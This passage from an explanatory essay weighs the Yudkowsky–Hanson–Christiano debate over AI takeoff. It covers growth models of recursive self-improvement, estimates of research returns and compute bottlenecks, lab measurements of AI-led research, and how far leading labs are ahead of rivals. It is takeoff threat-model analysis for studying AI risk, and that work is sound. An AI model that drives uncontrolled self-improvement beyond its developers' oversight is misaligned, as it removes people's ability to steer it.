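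Neither of them doubted that AI progress could explode. In an online conversation that September, Christiano sketched AI output doubling every year under human researchers, then in six months once AI had taken over the research, then in three. If that series continued, it would run out within a year:

6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months

This resembles Yudkowsky's 2008 story of chip engineers living inside their own computers. The dispute was about what would come first. Christiano argued that before anyone had an AI that could foom in a day, someone would have had one that could do it in a month, which would already have taken off. He expected AI to take over from human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, because if it were much faster, it would have taken over sooner.

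Yudkowsky replied that a slightly worse design can have a far smaller effect, as with chimpanzees, which have most of the human brain's machinery but don't get a tenth of the way to the Moon. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who joined the conversation, noticed that the two men were closer than they sounded. Yudkowsky thought the step from subhuman to superhuman AI might take two hours or a couple of years. Christiano ruled out two hours, but his view was roughly a couple of years.

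Yudkowsky said that Christiano's essay on takeoff seemed to come from the "same hostile universe" as Hanson's side of the 2008 debate. Hanson and Christiano both argued from how technology usually develops, but Christiano used a narrower reference class, fields in which people already invest heavily. He granted that DeepMind's Go programs had ended up perhaps ten years ahead of the earlier trend, and attributed this to how little anyone had spent on Go before. He expected AI companies to be spending enormous sums before takeoff, which would leave few large advances that an outsider could make cheaply. Yudkowsky answered that inventors often make the crucial discovery outside the areas where people are investing, as the Wright brothers did.

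Christiano also disagreed with Hanson's view that it was too early to build up a field around AI risk. He thought misaligned AI was dangerous at almost any takeoff speed, though a fast takeoff would make early preparation more useful.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a prediction to bet on. They did disagree on whether an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave this a probability of at least 16 percent, while Christiano's early estimate was below 4 percent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. This counts in Yudkowsky's favour as a forecaster, but Christiano had also said that a gold medal could come well before any massive economic impact, so the result is weak evidence about whether visible growth will precede a takeoff.

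### Scoring the 2008 predictions

In 2023 a LessWrong user went through the debate book to see whose predictions had held up. Using only that book made it harder to cherry-pick quotations. The reviewer chose questions on which strong evidence had arrived since the debate, and asked which debater's view would have left someone who believed it more surprised by that evidence. Five of the questions had fairly clear answers.

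| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Scored for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which will come first, hand-coded AI or software copies of brains? | AI | Brain copies, by a little | Yudkowsky, narrowly |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Will improvements to one system carry over to others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
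| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |

The reviewer concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, though other weightings gave anything from a tie to a clear win for him. Two further questions were too ambiguous to judge. One was how important human knowledge would be. AlphaGo Zero was evidence for Yudkowsky's view, but language models, which learn from a vast amount of human writing, were evidence for Hanson's. The other was whether AI would come from a few deep insights or many small ones.

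The results on sharing matter most for takeoff, because a lead is harder to keep if competitors can copy each improvement. They were also among the most disputed in the comments. Several readers thought Yudkowsky was closer to right about learned knowledge, since developers mostly train new models from scratch. Averaging two models' internal settings can combine what they know, but usually only if the models share a starting point and early training. Other readers cited research on transferring knowledge between models and the common practice of training small models on the outputs of larger ones.

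On computing power, one commenter thought that modern papers would have helped researchers in 2008 more than modern chips. Another thought the reviewer had been too kind to Hanson, whose admiration for Cyc suggested that he expected AI to need a lot of custom engineering for each skill. A third wanted to postpone judgment on most of the questions because the intelligence explosion the two men were arguing about hadn't happened yet.

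## The comparison tested against firms and AI progress, 2024 to 2026

Hanson took it as common knowledge that startups seldom grow as their founders project, and data on young firms support him. In Chicago Booth's *The Elusive Hockey-Stick Sales Curve*, the entrepreneurship professor Waverly Deutsch writes that most founders who seek early funding project revenue of $50 million or more within four or five years. Far fewer than 1 percent of companies come close. Deutsch looked at 1,007 American firms that started in 2004 and found that the survivors' average sales levelled off just under $900,000. Only 70 firms grew by more than 30 percent a year for their first three years, and even their sales peaked below $2.5 million.

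Few of these firms resemble the company in Hanson's imagined pitch. Only six reported raising outside equity, many were shops or service businesses, and a recession hit them all in their fifth year. An investor would want the success rate among firms that attract venture capital, which is higher. Deutsch's figures give a rough idea of how much higher. More than 400,000 firms with employees start in the US each year, and about 0.6 percent of them, or 2,400, get early money from venture capitalists. In mid-2016 about 170 private technology companies had valuations above $1 billion. Suppose that all of them came from ten years' worth of these startups, and that all had venture backing:

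170 ÷ 4,000,000 = 0.004%

170 ÷ 24,000 = 0.7%

Success is rare either way, but the second rate is about 170 times the first. An outside view of AI depends just as much on the choice of reference class.

Venture-backed firms also miss their own forecasts. In Germany, such startups heavily overestimated their revenue at every horizon from one to five years, and teams with management experience overestimated more. In a study of American venture-backed companies described by IESE Insight, Christopher Armstrong, Antonio Dávila, George Foster and John Hand found that firms often bias their multi-year forecasts. Founders have an obvious motive, since an optimistic plan can bring in money. Yudkowsky had a weaker motive, though his institute depended on donations.

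OpenAI's revenue has exceeded the standard founder's projection a thousandfold. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, four years after it released ChatGPT, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). That figure had barely moved in two months, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Third-quarter revenue was almost three times the figure a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). The adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, so the company spent more than two dollars for every dollar it took in.

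Neither the surge nor the plateau is much evidence for or against a foom. A company can triple its revenue by selling an unchanged model to three times as many people, and OpenAI has grown by using investors' money and other firms' chips. A foom could begin inside a lab whose sales were flat, and Yudkowsky expected something like that when he argued with Christiano. OpenAI is also only one firm, and people notice it because it succeeded, as they noticed Microsoft in 2008.

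### A growth model with room in the middle

The keyhole argument, that self-improvement will stall or explode, depends on how research effort turns into better AI. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a standard equation from the economist Charles Jones. Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much useful work a given amount of computing power can do, and let L be research effort. Leaving out a constant that sets the initial speed,

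dA/dt = A^(1−β) · L^λ

Here β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress at a given moment. Their ratio, r = λ/β, is how many times efficiency eventually doubles each time research effort doubles.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling software efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, so L = A and

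dA/dt = A^(1+λ−β)

Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The doublings get longer if r is below 1 and shorter if r is above 1, in which case the equation reaches infinity in a finite time.

With β at 0.5 and λ at 0.6, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the last. If λ is 0.4 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7 percent longer than the last. The table covers ten doublings of A, a gain of about a thousandfold, with the first assumed to take six months.

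| r | Time for a thousandfold gain | Length of the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7 years | 12 months |
| 1.0 | 5 years | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 3.7 years | 3 months |

The last row is mathematically an explosion, but people would have years to watch it. The first row is what Epoch AI calls a "fizzle", and it still produces a thousandfold gain within a decade. The threshold is much less sharp here than in Yudkowsky's uranium pile, where the reaction dies out at a multiplication factor of 0.9 and runs away at 1.1.

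A hard takeoff is still possible because the starting speed also matters, as it does in Yudkowsky's 2008 equations. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimate that software progress in language models has recently been about threefold a year, which is a doubling every seven and a half months. That is the pace with mostly human researchers. Suppose automation suddenly multiplied research effort by 100. With λ at 0.6, progress would speed up by a factor of 100^0.6, or about 16, and the first doubling would take two weeks. At r = 1.2, the thousandfold gain would then take about three and a half months.

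So a lot depends on whether automation arrives suddenly or gradually over several years, which was also the central disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano. The hundredfold case probably overstates the speed because, as Ho and Whitfill point out, the Jones equation doesn't limit how much research can happen in parallel. Even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

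### Estimates of r and the compute bottleneck

Epoch AI's best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure the gain from every update and record how many tests they run. The estimate of r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so values a little above 1 remain possible. For computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, the median estimates all exceed 1. But each of those estimates relies on comparing a single average growth rate with the number of people publishing in the field, and none is statistically distinguishable from 1. For the US economy as a whole, r is about 0.25 to 0.32.

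Ho and Whitfill, who wrote for Epoch AI, got a central estimate above 1 for language models by counting research papers. They also tried a method based on OpenAI's own inputs, which divides the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research inputs. They put software growth at 1.1 a year, compute growth at 1.3 and staff growth at 0.85, all as continuous rates, and gave compute a weight of about 0.67. If staff carry the rest of the weight,

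r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

That is very close to the threshold, and small changes to the guesses would push it over. For instance, the inputs leave out academic research, which OpenAI often draws on. If that research grew more slowly than OpenAI's own, including it would raise r.

All of these figures depend on the assumption that extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. AI researchers need chips to run experiments, and in a software-only takeoff the supply of chips is fixed. Ho and Whitfill consider a common production formula in which research effort is K^0.67 · L^0.33, where K is the compute for experiments and L is research labor. If only L grows, r is effectively cut to about a third, so it would have to exceed about 3 rather than 1 for the loop to explode, and all of their estimates are lower than that.

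In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) think the feedback could still overcome diminishing returns. They note in their forum summary that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs. If the compute needed per experiment falls in proportion as A rises, a fixed stock of chips can run more and more experiments, and the penalty in the formula disappears. The penalty would remain if researchers had to test their ideas at the scale of the largest current models, because those experiments would grow with the models.

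The historical record doesn't settle this. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two models to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Their baseline model implied that researchers could substitute for compute, but the model that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments implied that they could not. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* presents a model from the research group Forethought. A commenter worried that readers would mistake its formal presentation for evidence, which is a reasonable concern when the evidence is this thin.

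The estimates of r therefore don't justify either side's confidence. They cluster around the one value that would be an unlikely coincidence under the keyhole argument, but they are too imprecise to show that AI research will stay near it.

### Measured acceleration inside the labs

By late 2026 AI was doing a good deal of AI research, so people could start measuring the self-improvement loop. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out measures of how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee it, and where the compute goes. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) kept the quotation marks around "leads", which seems wise because people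 still supervised the work and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

In November, OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimated that in October its agents finished 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of the jobs that involved monitoring training runs but only a quarter of the complex coding tasks for running finished models. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so 46 percent isn't the share of all research that agents could do.

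Both companies measured how much work AI does. That amount can rise a lot without speeding up research much if the remaining work is a bottleneck. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes the size of this effect. It quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain the company had observed. Redwood's author guesses that researchers working five times as fast would be enough. If Anthropic is right, most of the gain in researchers' speed would not turn into faster model improvement, and the loop would be much weaker.

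The best measurement of overall pace comes from METR, an independent evaluator that spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October. It reviewed performance data on released and unreleased models, along with staffing, compute and employee surveys. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current speedup to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave speedups between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including other labs' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

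Globaia adds that the comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, and that the gain came mainly from AI assisting people rather than working alone. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

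A doubling of pace is a big change, but it doesn't establish a self-feeding loop. For that, the faster research must produce AI that speeds up research again, by enough to offset the growing difficulty of the work. Progress had already sped up once without AI systems doing research as the obvious cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of general ability began growing almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time labs turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

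Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That conclusion depends almost entirely on whether the acceleration does compound. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that an AI able to design and develop its successor autonomously doesn't exist yet and isn't inevitable.

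### TasteVal and the self-feeding loop

The most direct evidence on the compute bottleneck comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). The paper defines research taste as skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, and its benchmark measures the last two. In each of eight tasks, a model proposes experiments, a separate coding agent runs them, and the model decides what to try next. The model has 40 hours per task on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip. The researchers had 24 human experts attempt the tasks under the same conditions, at least two per task, and kept the best human attempt on each.

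A model's score is a compute multiplier. If the best expert needed 20 hours of chip time to reach a result and the model needed 10, the multiplier is 2. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. Better taste has the same effect as more chips, so it would meet the need of a lab short of compute.

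However, the quality of the final result did not accelerate in the same way. Measured against the best expert's, it doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Recent models reach a good answer much sooner than earlier models did, but their best answers are still improving at the old rate. The trend in quality may matter more for a takeoff, because a lab that has used up the easy improvements needs better ideas, not just faster ones.

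Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Most of the stronger ones combined published methods, some modified a method, and none contained a newly invented component. The humans invented nothing either, and forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention. The tasks are also tidier than real research. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant.

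Jaffe and Sherburn then use a model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues to ask whether the loop could sustain itself. In that model, progress sustains itself only if each point a system gains on Epoch AI's index raises effective research effort by about 15 percent. Cunningham's group estimated the actual effect at about 9 percent, without accounting for taste. Jaffe and Sherburn add the TasteVal trend and find that the loop would sustain itself in a fully automated lab across most of the plausible range for the returns to better researchers.

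The result depends heavily on its assumptions. If a third of research spending still goes to people, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30 percent of the budget. Ho and Whitfill guessed that compute took 59 to 75 percent of research spending at labs like OpenAI. At those shares, progress at a partly automated lab would speed up without exploding, and an explosion would require nearly full automation. Jaffe and Sherburn call their calculations naive extrapolations and assume that a trend measured on single chips holds for the huge clusters that labs use.

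### How far ahead the leaders are

Even a fast takeoff needn't be local. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated that on 3 December the best model that anyone can download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open model was about six months behind. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). These gaps are much closer to Hanson's picture, in which ideas leak and rivals keep up, than to one in which a basement project gets far ahead of everyone else.

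These comparisons cover released models, though, and a lab's internal lead might be larger. Anthropic told METR that it was redacting "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks some of its advantage hasn't leaked.

The same lag in months also leaves a rival further behind as progress speeds up. Suppose software efficiency doubles every six months. A rival three months behind has software about 70 percent as efficient as the leader's. If the doubling time falls to one month, the leader's software is 8 times as efficient as the rival's, and if it falls to a week, about 8,000 times. The present gaps are therefore evidence against a local takeoff starting from today's pace, but gaps of the same length would do little to stop a leader from pulling far ahead in the very fast takeoff Yudkowsky had in mind. A takeoff's speed partly determines how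 local it is, and Hanson's case for a worldwide transition is strongest if r stays near 1 and automation comes gradually.

### Where the forecasts stand

Hanson and Yudkowsky continue to disagree. In a 2024 debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, Hanson still put the probability of an AI catastrophe below 1 percent. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave their view in the title of their 2025 book about superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

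Younger forecasters disagree mostly about dates. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid recent progress in mathematics. Mathematics is a striking but imperfect precedent, because a computer can check a proof without running a compute-heavy experiment, and the compute bottleneck comes from such experiments.

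Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, was more cautious in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published the same month. He gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Even that date is far sooner than Hanson's earlier estimate that human-level AI was at least a century away. Erdil's probability of an explosion within about two years is also many times higher than any Hanson has given for a foom, though Erdil's explosion needn't be local or take only a weekend.
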